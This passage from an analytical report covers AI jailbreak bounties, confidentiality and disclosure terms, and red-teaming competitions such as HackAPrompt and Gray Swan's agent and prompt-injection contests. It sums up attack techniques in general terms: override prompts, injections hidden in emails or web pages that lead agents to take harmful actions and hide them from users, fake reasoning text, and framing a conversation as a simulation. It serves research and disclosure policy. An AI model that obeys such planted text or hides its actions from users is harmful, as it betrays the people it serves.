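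The exclusion of jailbreaks is slightly unclear. OpenAI's examples of what it won't pay for are trivial, such as getting the model to be rude or to repeat facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI also says it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have discrete fixes. A finder with a serious jailbreak could try to use that provision but would probably fail, since OpenAI holds that model safety issues lack such fixes.

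OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only through private campaigns that require admission, apart from a challenge for an open-weight model on the competition site Kaggle. The rounds it has advertised all concern biological risks, and the first two also included chemistry. The British institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 for cyberattacks, but a member of the public who found one of those would have had no advertised way to get paid for it.

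### What participants must keep secret

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish summaries of their confidentiality terms, but the contracts that participants sign may contain more, including exceptions. In each of its first three rounds, OpenAI used the same wording to say that the NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July 2026, it said only that participants would sign an NDA. Anthropic gives a longer list of what its terms cover.

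| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The programme and one's own part in it | Not mentioned | Participants may disclose both |
| Prompts and jailbreaks | Confidential | Confidential unless Anthropic expressly consents, even after a fix |
| The model's answers | Confidential | Not listed, but within a general ban on revealing other programme information |
| Test questions | Not listed | Confidential |
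| Details of classifiers and other safeguards | Not listed | Confidential |
| Information about the models tested | Not listed | Confidential |
| Other participants' identities | Not listed | Confidential |
| Correspondence with the company | Confidential | Not listed, but within the general ban |
| Date on which the duty ends | None given | None given |
| The company's own use of reports | Not mentioned | Anthropic may use, share and publish them indefinitely |

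OpenAI's list is shorter than Anthropic's but not obviously more lenient. "Findings" is a broad term that could cover a general description of a weakness, or even the fact that all the questions had been answered. Anthropic's terms are clearer about what participants may say, and at least let them tell an employer or a conference that they took part.

The clause about resolved jailbreaks is the most restrictive. Even after Anthropic retrains its classifiers to block a reported jailbreak, the participant who reported it needs Anthropic's consent to describe it in a research paper, however many years later, or to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic is free to pass the report on. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Participants bound by the bounty's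 terms have to rely on Anthropic to do this, and cannot warn other developers themselves if it doesn't.

Finders can avoid these terms by using Anthropic's unpaid reporting channels, one of which lets them publish after agreeing on the timing. Those who accept the terms give up control over publication in return for free access to a model for testing and the chance of a reward.

### Secrecy with and without a deadline

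Coordinated disclosure also starts with a period of silence, but researchers can eventually publish. According to SecurityWeek, the Safety Bug Bounty follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty with several additions, so a person who reports a prompt injection presumably gets the same 90-day target for publication. The advertised terms of the biology bounty include no such target.

Anthropic follows dated disclosure for vulnerabilities that it uses its models to find in other organisations' software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out how long the company will wait before making them public. The policy generally does not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* describes the shorter deadlines that will apply to reports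 sent from 1 January 2027.

| Step | Policy of March 2026 | Reports sent from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a high-severity or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Disclosing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

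Anthropic explained that the older norms assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that "independent rediscovery of the same bug was unlikely". It now thinks both assumptions are false. AI models help write patches, and Anthropic says it is seeing the same vulnerability found again more often. If someone else is likely to find a flaw within weeks, a long silence protects the vendor less than it seems to, and meanwhile the software's users don't know they are at risk.

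The same reasoning applies at least partly to jailbreaks. The British institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in only hours, and OpenAI found others by automated search, so a well-equipped attacker could probably find some too. This weakens the assumption that a jailbreak stays unknown because its finder signed an NDA, although it isn't evidence of rediscovery in the strict sense, since nobody has reported that the two efforts found the same jailbreak.

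Disclosure deadlines also have drawbacks. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about one in eight. The share is low partly because patches take time, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Even so, a 30-day deadline will probably make some flaws public before anyone has fixed them. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic was holding serious findings past its own 90-day limit and giving the maintainers another 30 days before publication.

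Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of these findings. Before it notifies a maintainer, it publishes a hash of the finding, a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them. After the report goes out, the ledger shows the date of discovery and the severity. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed. A similar ledger for jailbreaks would let outsiders see how many reports a company had received, how serious they were and how long each had stayed open, without revealing how to carry out an attack.

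In May 2026, Anthropic relaxed a confidentiality rule under pressure in Project Glasswing, which gave around 50 major organisations early access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws. Partners at first had to keep their discoveries within the programme, and critics said that this left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that partners could now share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The March 2026 terms of the jailbreak bounty give participants no such general permission.

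### The case for keeping jailbreaks secret

The companies have a good reply to some of this, at least for biology. A complete report of a successful biological jailbreak includes the answers that the safeguards were supposed to block, and retraining a classifier does not make those answers any safer to publish. The details of a software flaw, by contrast, lose most of their value to attackers once users have installed the patch.

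The test questions can be sensitive too, since a well-chosen set shows where someone trying to make a weapon most needs help. OpenAI has a similar concern about four scenarios it developed involving novel biological threats. It withheld them from its GPT-5.6 card because they may be information hazards, meaning facts that could do harm by becoming known, but it has shared them with selected third parties.

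A jailbreak may also have no complete fix. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and thinks any model likely has some universal ones. If a developer has blocked only the reported version, publishing it gives attackers a good starting point for a variant. This is probably why Anthropic's terms also cover resolved jailbreaks.

These arguments justify keeping the answers secret permanently, and probably the questions and the exact prompts for as long as variants might work. They are much weaker reasons for keeping everything else the NDAs cover secret. Announcing that someone passed all five questions does not help anyone build a weapon. A general description of a technique carries some risk, but Anthropic has published such descriptions of the attacks that beat its earlier classifiers, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable in some cases. The NDA leaves this judgement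 to the company that an unfavourable result would embarrass.

Deadlines are still possible when there is no complete fix. Some software flaws can only be closed by changing an internet standard, which may take far longer than 30 days. Under Anthropic's new policy, it agrees a separate timeline with the vendor for these flaws. A jailbreak bounty could similarly set a negotiated date for publishing a general account that leaves out the prompts and answers. The finder would also need permission to warn other affected developers straight away.

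### Safe harbour and third-party reporting

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments from developers that would make it safer to test models without joining a company's programme. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people under US computer-crime or copyright law for good-faith research. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to suspend or otherwise penalise these researchers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if an account is penalised anyway.

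In return, researchers would agree to test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users and report their findings promptly. They would keep the details confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days, or for longer if publication would break the law. The proposal also allows stricter rules for the most dangerous exploits, so it could address much of the companies' concern about biology while still giving most findings a publication date.

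There is evidence for the problem, but it is anecdotal. Longpre and his co-authors knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In the case they do describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. They collected their other observations in informal discussions with colleagues. They point out that this leaves out anyone too worried to do the research at all, so it is hard to tell how much research the fear of suspension prevents.

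In 2024 both Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether research was in good faith, so researchers could not be sure of protection until the company had seen their results. Longpre and colleagues want good faith judged afterwards by the researcher's conduct, in court if necessary. They suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet people for access, so that companies could not just favour friendly researchers. Malicious users might pose as researchers, but under the proposal anyone who broke the rules or the law would lose the protection. Judging conduct afterwards is better suited to settling lawsuits than to preventing misuse, because a ruling months later cannot retract a dangerous answer. Developers would still need to keep their classifiers running on researchers' accounts, or vet researchers carefully before switching the classifiers off.

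A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal charges, because governments decide whether to prosecute. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but Longpre and his colleagues wanted clearer official guidance for research on AI models.

Longpre and Appel's related 2025 proposal for coordinated flaw reporting is about getting reports to every affected developer. Legal protection had not improved much by then. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

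HackerOne (2026), whose platform hosts Anthropic's bounty, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. It covers tests of model behaviour, including attempts to bypass safety measures. HackerOne says the framework follows recommendations including those in the 2024 safe-harbour proposal and a 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Organisations on the platform can use it alongside HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, but only the older one is on by default for new programmes. Opting in to the AI version does not oblige them to accept or pay for jailbreak reports. HackerOne also advises organisations not to decide on their own whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively.

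Few AI developers seem to have adopted a safe harbour for AI research so far. OpenAI went furthest in response to the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of the new wording somewhat ambiguous. HackerOne's guide to its safe harbours does not name any AI developer that has adopted the AI version. It names organisations such as General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence as examples of safe harbour in general. A HackerOne record for Anthropic's old vulnerability disclosure programme, now closed, shows the security version switched on and the AI field blank. The blank field does not show that Anthropic refused the AI version, and it is not evidence about the programme that replaced the old one.

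Even if every developer adopted a safe harbour, bounty participants would still have to keep quiet. A safe harbour protects testers from lawsuits and suspensions, but it does not release them from a confidentiality agreement they signed to join a bounty.

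## Open competitions: HackAPrompt, Gray Swan Arena and others

OpenAI and Anthropic choose who joins their jailbreak bounties and make participants sign NDAs. Competitions are usually open to anyone, and the organiser sets the tasks, ranks the entrants and may publish some or all of the attacks. A bounty pays for findings that reach a fixed standard, whereas a competition gives most of its prize money to whoever did best. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge combined features of both, since anyone could enter but the advertised prizes were only for people who passed every level.

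Large competitions receive too many entries for people to read, so a program or a language model judges most of them. Contests in which competitors submit written reports tend to use a panel instead. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes one such contest, where judges assessed the flaws that competitors reported in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

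Many of these contests cover prompt injection as much as jailbreaking. They are still relevant to jailbreaks because both attacks rely on similar wording tricks and because the organisers have tried several ways of publishing what they collect.

### HackAPrompt

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a contest that attracted more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. In each of its ten levels, the organisers gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and the entrant supplied the input text. Entrants tried to make the model abandon the task and either print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key. A program could check for these outputs, and nobody had to produce anything dangerous to win.

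For each level, entrants could choose to attack GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or Flan-T5-XXL. They worked alone or in teams of up to four and could submit up to 500 sets of ten prompts a day. The organisers reran every prompt on the chosen model, with randomness set as low as possible, before awarding points.

The score for a level was its difficulty, from 1 to 10, multiplied by the difference between a constant and the prompt's length in tokens. Points doubled if the target was ChatGPT, which had been harder to break in trials. The paper's formula gives the constant as 100,000, but its worked example uses 10,000. In that example, a 500-token prompt that beats ChatGPT on a difficulty-3 level earns 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points. The organisers penalised length because successful prompts were often very long and people had suggested limiting the length of user input as a defence.

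Entrants solved nine of the ten levels within a few days. Nobody ever solved the tenth, which allowed only emoji. Prizes totalled $37,500, and the winning team received $5,000 in cash and $7,000 in sponsors' credits.

The competition produced two datasets. One contains 560,161 anonymous prompts that people tried out on the website, of which 7.7% worked. The other contains 41,596 prompts from formal submissions, of which 83.2% worked. Schulhoff and colleagues combined these with earlier research to sort attacks into 29 techniques, including one new to them that exploited the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. They then had GPT-4 classify 1,000 of the prompts, and it agreed with their labels about 75% of the time. Almost every prompt combined at least two instructions, for example one to ignore the original task and another to print the phrase.

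Schulhoff and colleagues published the whole dataset without giving companies early access. They had told their 13 sponsors, including OpenAI, about this plan before the contest began. They argued that working jailbreaks were already easy to find online, that the prompts themselves contained nothing harmful, and that publication would alert developers to the problem.

The harmless target is the strongest of these reasons. The availability of other jailbreaks is a weaker reason, because a large set of prompts labeled by whether they worked is more useful to an attacker than scattered posts. The paper also says that attackers could adapt the techniques to produce other output, such as hateful text. Still, the models of 2023 could do much less damage than those of 2026, and few entrants probably learned anything from the contest that would help with a weapon.

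The contest also helped train people who later took part in bounties. Valen Tagliabue, one of the winners and a co-author of the paper, later won a prize in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge. A second edition, HackAPrompt 2.0, followed that year.

### Gray Swan Arena and the 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Arena as a continuing series of contests. Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* announced an early one for September 2024, which offered $40,000 for breaking as many models as possible as quickly as possible and promised winners priority when they applied for jobs at the company. Between the big contests, Gray Swan sets new challenges every Wednesday, which its *Proving Ground* advertises as a way to build a record that leads to paid security work. Many past contests stay open and still award prizes, according to Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*.

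Gray Swan's *Latest News* calls the $300,000 for the October 2026 relaunch the "largest-ever prize pool". That can only mean the largest in the Arena, because OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest the year before.

The biggest Arena contest with published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists a prize pool of $171,800, with money from the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants attacked AI agents, which can use tools as well as chat, in 44 simulated settings. One agent was a medical clerk that had to keep patients' records private, and another sold insulin at a regulated price. The tools were also simulated, so successful attacks did no real harm.

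New tasks appeared in four weekly waves. Entrants did not know which of the 22 models they were attacking, and several had not yet been released. The prizes rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model, which affected the kinds of attacks people looked for.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the entries were judged. For some tasks, a program checked whether the agent had made a forbidden tool call. For others, three language models read the conversation and decided by majority vote. Some tasks used both methods. An entrant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model, then to a person at the British institute.

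The automatic judges made mistakes. In one task, entrants had to make the agent write in French against its instructions, and one passed by getting it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. The researchers used a stricter judge when they later selected attacks for a benchmark, but the headline totals probably include some false successes.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and the judges accepted more than 62,000 of them. Every model failed on every type of task at least once. Prize money averaged less than $3 per accepted attack, but most of these attacks did only one thing in one setting, so the average is a poor guide to what a universal jailbreak would cost.

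The paper measures success rates per user session, not per attempt. Attacks hidden in outside material, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions. Attacks in which the entrant addressed the agent directly, which are closer to what this report calls jailbreaks, succeeded in 5.7%.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the share that transferred at 15–50%. Attacks on the more resistant models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks were also easy to adapt to new tasks. One template succeeded on 58% of the tasks against Gemini 1.5 Flash when the researchers changed only the harmful request.

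Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the successful entries for their benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART). When they tried these on 19 models, most failed on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, also failed.

Someone who held the full set could therefore break most agents of that time in an afternoon. The researchers kept the leaderboard private to discourage misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. The paper says in places that the benchmark and its test cases will be released, but it includes only a few shortened attacks and the full set-up of five tasks.

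### The 2026 results on hidden instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Arena contest with a harder goal. Entrants had to plant text in an email, file or web page that made the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final answer. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

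The contest lasted three weeks, offered $40,000, and covered 41 scenarios and 13 models. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

These rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any separate classifiers or filters and ran most models without step-by-step reasoning, so the models tested had less protection than many products have.

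Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models did best. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper. The ranking is probably still sound, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and entrants could not easily favor a sponsor's models. Gray Swan, which hosted the contest, gave the models random false names that differed for each entrant. The researchers note, however, that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

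To test whether attacks that work on one model also work on others, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A successful attack on a well-defended model is therefore much more useful to a misuser than a successful attack on a weak one.

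A single entrant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that all presented the conversation as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Whether an attack like that spreads may depend heavily on what one person decides to do with it.

### OpenAI's Kaggle challenge

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and opened a $500,000 contest to find flaws in it, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The contest ran on Kaggle, and Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, notes that OpenAI wanted "novel" vulnerabilities, meaning ones nobody had identified before.

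According to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition*, teams of up to five had 21 days, and experts from OpenAI and other laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), published by a German research centre whose members did well in the challenge, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries.

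The rules on publication were almost the opposite of those in OpenAI's biology bounty, which had started a week earlier. According to TheJoAI's *Red-Teaming Challenge*, a listing of the contest, a team could report up to five issues, each in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It also had to write up its methods on Kaggle and upload its findings there as datasets. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner, one of the prize-winners, links to another team's public Kaggle entry.

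OpenAI therefore required secrecy for one set of attacks and documentation on a public website for the other. Publication makes more sense for an open-weight model. OpenAI cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so secrecy would not give it time to protect them. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so attackers have less need for a clever prompt. The people who most need to know about the flaws are those building products on the model, and OpenAI has no reliable way to reach them privately.

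The main risk is that an attack on the open model also works on a closed one. Dziemian and colleagues checked for this before publishing, and the 95 attacks on Qwen they released had all failed against every closed model they tested. A team that uploads its own findings to Kaggle may not have checked.

### People against automated attacks

A 2025 contest was designed to test defences more than models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which their inventors had reported as almost unbeatable. The researchers broke most of them more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each defence. Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie, co-authors who gave HackAPrompt as their affiliation, organised the part of the study that used human attackers.

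More than 500 entrants attacked ten models and five defences. Entrants did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The entrant with the shortest successful prompt on each challenge also held a $200 prize, which passed to anyone who found a shorter one. The top seven entrants shared a further $14,600.

The researchers compared the contestants with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search could make up to 800 attempts. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because there were many of them and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contest shows that a crowd finds attacks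 that a single automated run misses, but not that a typical person is better than the software.

Success rates within the contest are also hard to interpret. Entrants succeeded in 9.3% of their submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had no defence, and in 23.8% when a detector called PromptGuard was protecting it. The higher rate is probably because entrants had learned from the undefended version of the same task, or because more skilled entrants tried the defended one, rather than because the detector made the model easier to attack.

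Nasr and colleagues told the companies whose models they used about the contest's purpose and scope. They published success rates for the human attacks and many complete examples of the automated ones. They acknowledge that others could misuse their methods, but argue that hiding them would be more dangerous because developers would keep trusting defences that don't work.

### Who receives the attacks

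| Contest or bounty | What developers and governments receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | The public dataset, with no early access | More than 600,000 prompts |
| Anthropic's challenge, February 2025 | Anthropic has all the entries | Results and the general types of attack that worked |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, March–April 2025 | The British institute sees entries that reach a final appeal; the paper sets no terms for sharing with developers | Results and a few shortened attacks; a promised release of test cases |
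| OpenAI's Kaggle challenge, August 2025 | OpenAI's experts help to judge the entries | Reports and datasets that teams post on Kaggle |
| The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | Companies learn the purpose and scope | Success rates, and complete examples of automated attacks |
| Gray Swan's injection contest, results in March 2026 | Partner developers get attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones; the British and US institutes get everything | 95 attacks, and software for testing new ones |
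| OpenAI's biology bounties, from July 2025 | OpenAI has all the reports | Apparently no results so far |

The arrangement for the 2026 injection results is the most careful of these. Developers get data for improving their models, two government bodies get the complete set, and the public gets attacks that seem unlikely to work on the leading closed models. Gray Swan will also test other people's models against the selected attacks on request. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, has promoted such contests as a way to find out how well AI systems withstand attack.

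The sharing terms can leave out developers whose models are vulnerable to an attack. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, but they go to Anthropic, whose model was the least vulnerable. OpenAI would receive one of them only if an entrant had also used it successfully on an OpenAI model or an open-weight one. The government institutes could warn the other developers, but the paper describes no procedure for this.

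Dziemian and colleagues write in one place that they share attack data with the "respective frontier labs", and in another that they share it with lab partners in the contest. They do not name Google as a partner, although its Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest failure rate. If they share the data only with partners, Google had no automatic right to it.

### How long attacks keep working

The case for withholding attacks depends on how long they stay dangerous. HackAPrompt's organisers warned in 2023 that the competition's prompts might not work on later versions of the same models. They had already found at least 6,000 that worked only some of the time. In the 2026 study, successful attacks also sometimes failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a single published prompt is less reliable than its record of success suggests.

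In a better test of how age affects an attack, Nasr and colleagues ran a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark released in 2024, on models available in 2025. Without added defences, it succeeded in 35% of cases against Llama 3.3, 30% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% against GPT-5 Mini. Two of the models were therefore still vulnerable to an attack that had been public for about a year, while GPT-5 Mini's developer had apparently blocked it. The automated search still succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time, so blocking the published text had not removed the underlying weakness.

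The 2026 contest supports the same conclusion. Of the 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% still worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The drop exaggerates the improvement, because the sample included attacks written specifically to beat the older model. None of these studies follows the same attacks month by month on a model that its developer keeps updating, which would be the most direct evidence.

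General techniques last longer than particular prompts. In the agent contest of spring 2025, a common and successful approach was to add text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The gpt-oss entry that ndurner admired used the same idea a few months later, and the technique had the highest success rate of 27 strategies in the 2026 results. Several developers had still not stopped it. The earlier paper had described the technique, so the later entrants may have learned it from publications instead of discovering it themselves.

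This limits both the harm and the benefit of publishing old prompts. Training a model on a large public collection of attacks may not protect it against adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences built this way and broke all of them, in one case raising the success rate from 2% on a standard set of attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Public collections are more useful for comparing models and for showing which kinds of attack need better defences, though a good score against old attacks can still give false confidence.

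Most of that benefit does not require making the prompts public. Reflection, which develops open-weight models, lists Gray Swan's injection tests and a public Gray Swan bounty among the outside checks of its new model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But if only Gray Swan and its partners hold the attacks, other researchers cannot easily check the judging or test their own ideas on the data. Gray Swan also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks.

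Publishing everything at once was reasonable for HackAPrompt, where the goal was to make the model output a harmless phrase, and is easy to defend for an open-weight model. It would have been reckless for the ART attacks, which broke almost every agent within 100 attempts. Delaying the release of such attacks makes more sense than keeping them secret permanently. Gray Swan hopes to publish new results every quarter, and it already reruns old attacks on new models. It could use those reruns to decide when to release an older set, withholding only the attacks that still work on current models.

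## How payout rules steer what finders look for and report

Payout rules can influence where people who attack models for money spend their time. Researchers have studied how people respond to such rules in software bounties since at least 2013. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of jailbreak bounties, so anyone judging their rules has to reason from the bounties' terms and the software evidence.

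### Near misses and partial awards

OpenAI promises its full biology reward only for a prompt that passes every question, while Anthropic pays on a sliding scale. The difference matters most to a finder who has nearly succeeded. Suppose a technique passes nine of ten questions and the top reward is $25,000. Solving the last question would earn the finder another $2,500 on a scale that pays equally for each question, but the whole $25,000 under an all-or-nothing rule.

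An all-or-nothing rule gives skilled finders a strong reason to turn a near miss into a complete jailbreak, the kind of finding the developer most needs to know about, but it gives less skilled finders little reason to take part. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 software bug bounty hunters. Three of them judged programmes mainly by the payouts for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything more severe.

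A sliding payout scale encourages finders to report partial results, which show the developer where a safeguard is starting to fail. But it also pays people to raise their scores without making the answers more dangerous, as the rambling answers in Anthropic's prototype test showed. Anthropic has since moved towards a compromise that pays more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones.

OpenAI says it may make smaller awards for partial wins, at its discretion. This probably attracts few finders, because they can't know whether they will be paid or how much, but it might persuade someone who already has a partial result to submit it. When Mozilla published a payout table for its web bounty, it argued that hunters could devote their time to bugs they knew would earn money. In a survey of 159 hunters by Akgul and colleagues, the payout table ranked third among 15 considerations in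 choosing a programme, just behind the expected reward.

Discretion also creates distrust. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment of a bug, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. Developers still need some discretion, because nobody can list every kind of jailbreak in advance. Anthropic used it generously when it paid two entrants who had not qualified for a prize in its public challenge. But developers can let finders argue their case. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* invites researchers to help rate the severity of their bugs, although a committee makes the final decision.

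### One prize or many

In its first three rounds, OpenAI promised $25,000 only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. To compare this with paying everyone who succeeds, suppose five finders compete, each with the same independent chance *p* of success. Each success is a different jailbreak, and all successful finders are equally likely to be first.

If five finders each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Under the first-winner rule, each finder's expected reward is that chance times $5,000, a fifth of the $25,000 prize. If the company pays $25,000 for every success, each finder's expected reward is *p* × $25,000.

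| Each finder's chance of success | Expected reward, first winner only | Expected reward, every success paid | Average number of successful finders who miss the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,050 | $2,500 | 0.1 |
| 25% | $3,810 | $6,250 | 0.5 |
| 50% | $4,840 | $12,500 | 1.5 |

When each finder has a 10% chance of success, the first-winner rule reduces the expected reward by about 18%. At 50%, it reduces it by 61%. The rule therefore weakens the incentive most when the safeguard is weakest and there is most to report. It also leaves more people with a working jailbreak that the company hasn't promised to pay for. Having more finders lowers the expected reward further. With 20 finders and a 10% chance each, it falls to about $1,100 under the first-winner rule.

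Paying for every success costs more. If each finder has a 50% chance of success, the company would expect to spend $62,500 instead of about $24,200. But offering about $9,700 per success would keep its expected spending at about $24,200. Each finder would expect to earn the same as under the first-winner rule, and the second and third to succeed would still have a reason to report.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that each success is a different jailbreak. Finders read the same papers and may try the same techniques, so several could find the same jailbreak. A company that pays only for novel findings, as Anthropic does, would then pay once, just as it would under a first-winner rule. The first-winner rule also encourages speed, which is useful if misusers are looking for the same weakness. And the calculation holds the number of finders and their effort fixed, but a lower expected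 reward would presumably cause some people to drop out.

### Duplicates and jailbreaks that are already public

Anthropic's written rules on duplicate reports are stricter for ordinary security bugs than for jailbreaks. Under the May 2026 rules for security bugs, Anthropic pays only for the first report of a bug that it can fully reproduce, and it pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This is reasonable for faulty code, because engineers can usually trace several symptoms to the same lines.

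The cause of a jailbreak is harder to identify. Two codes that both hide an answer from a classifier could count as one weakness or two. If the company treats them as one, someone with a new variant has no reason to report it, even if the last fix did not block it. If the company treats them as two, people can collect repeated payments for trivial changes.

A company also loses information if finders stop sending duplicates. If two people independently find the same jailbreak, a misuser probably could too, so the second report is a reason to fix the problem sooner. Mozilla decided to accept duplicates in some cases, according to silversurfer's forum post *Mozilla offers bigger rewards for Firefox vulnerabilities*. A cheaper measure is to show the second finder the original report. Four of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said being added to it, even without payment, reassured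 them that the company was telling the truth.

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty has a related problem. One of its stated aims is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through one central, legitimate channel. But Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each "novel" universal jailbreak, and the terms don't specify whether it must be new to the world or only new to Anthropic.

If a jailbreak must be new to the world to earn a reward, someone who notices one on a forum earns nothing for reporting it, and still has to apply to Anthropic's programme and sign an NDA first. If it only has to be new to Anthropic, the same person could earn a large reward for copying a stranger's post, and a finder could publish a jailbreak anonymously and then report it under their own name.

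A small flat payment for the first report of a public jailbreak would largely solve this. It would compensate someone for the few minutes the report takes, without making it worthwhile to publish a jailbreak just to claim the money. Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email from anyone but doesn't pay for them.

### Fixed questions and excluded subjects

Both companies test universal jailbreaks on a fixed set of questions, so finders know exactly what they have to achieve and staff can compare reports. But a finder can tune a technique to those questions and earns nothing extra for making it work on others. A developer could guard against this by holding some questions back and trying the winning technique on them before paying the full reward. Anthropic has replaced some of its questions between rounds, which prevents people from reusing old answers but does not test whether a technique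 works on questions its finder never saw.

The choice of subject probably has a stronger effect. Akgul and colleagues found that a programme's scope, meaning the systems and types of bug it covers, mattered most to hunters choosing where to work, ahead of money. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope, mostly because it gave them more chances to find something. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their advertised jailbreak rewards to biology, which gives people who know more about cyberattacks or fraud little financial reason to look for jailbreaks in those areas.

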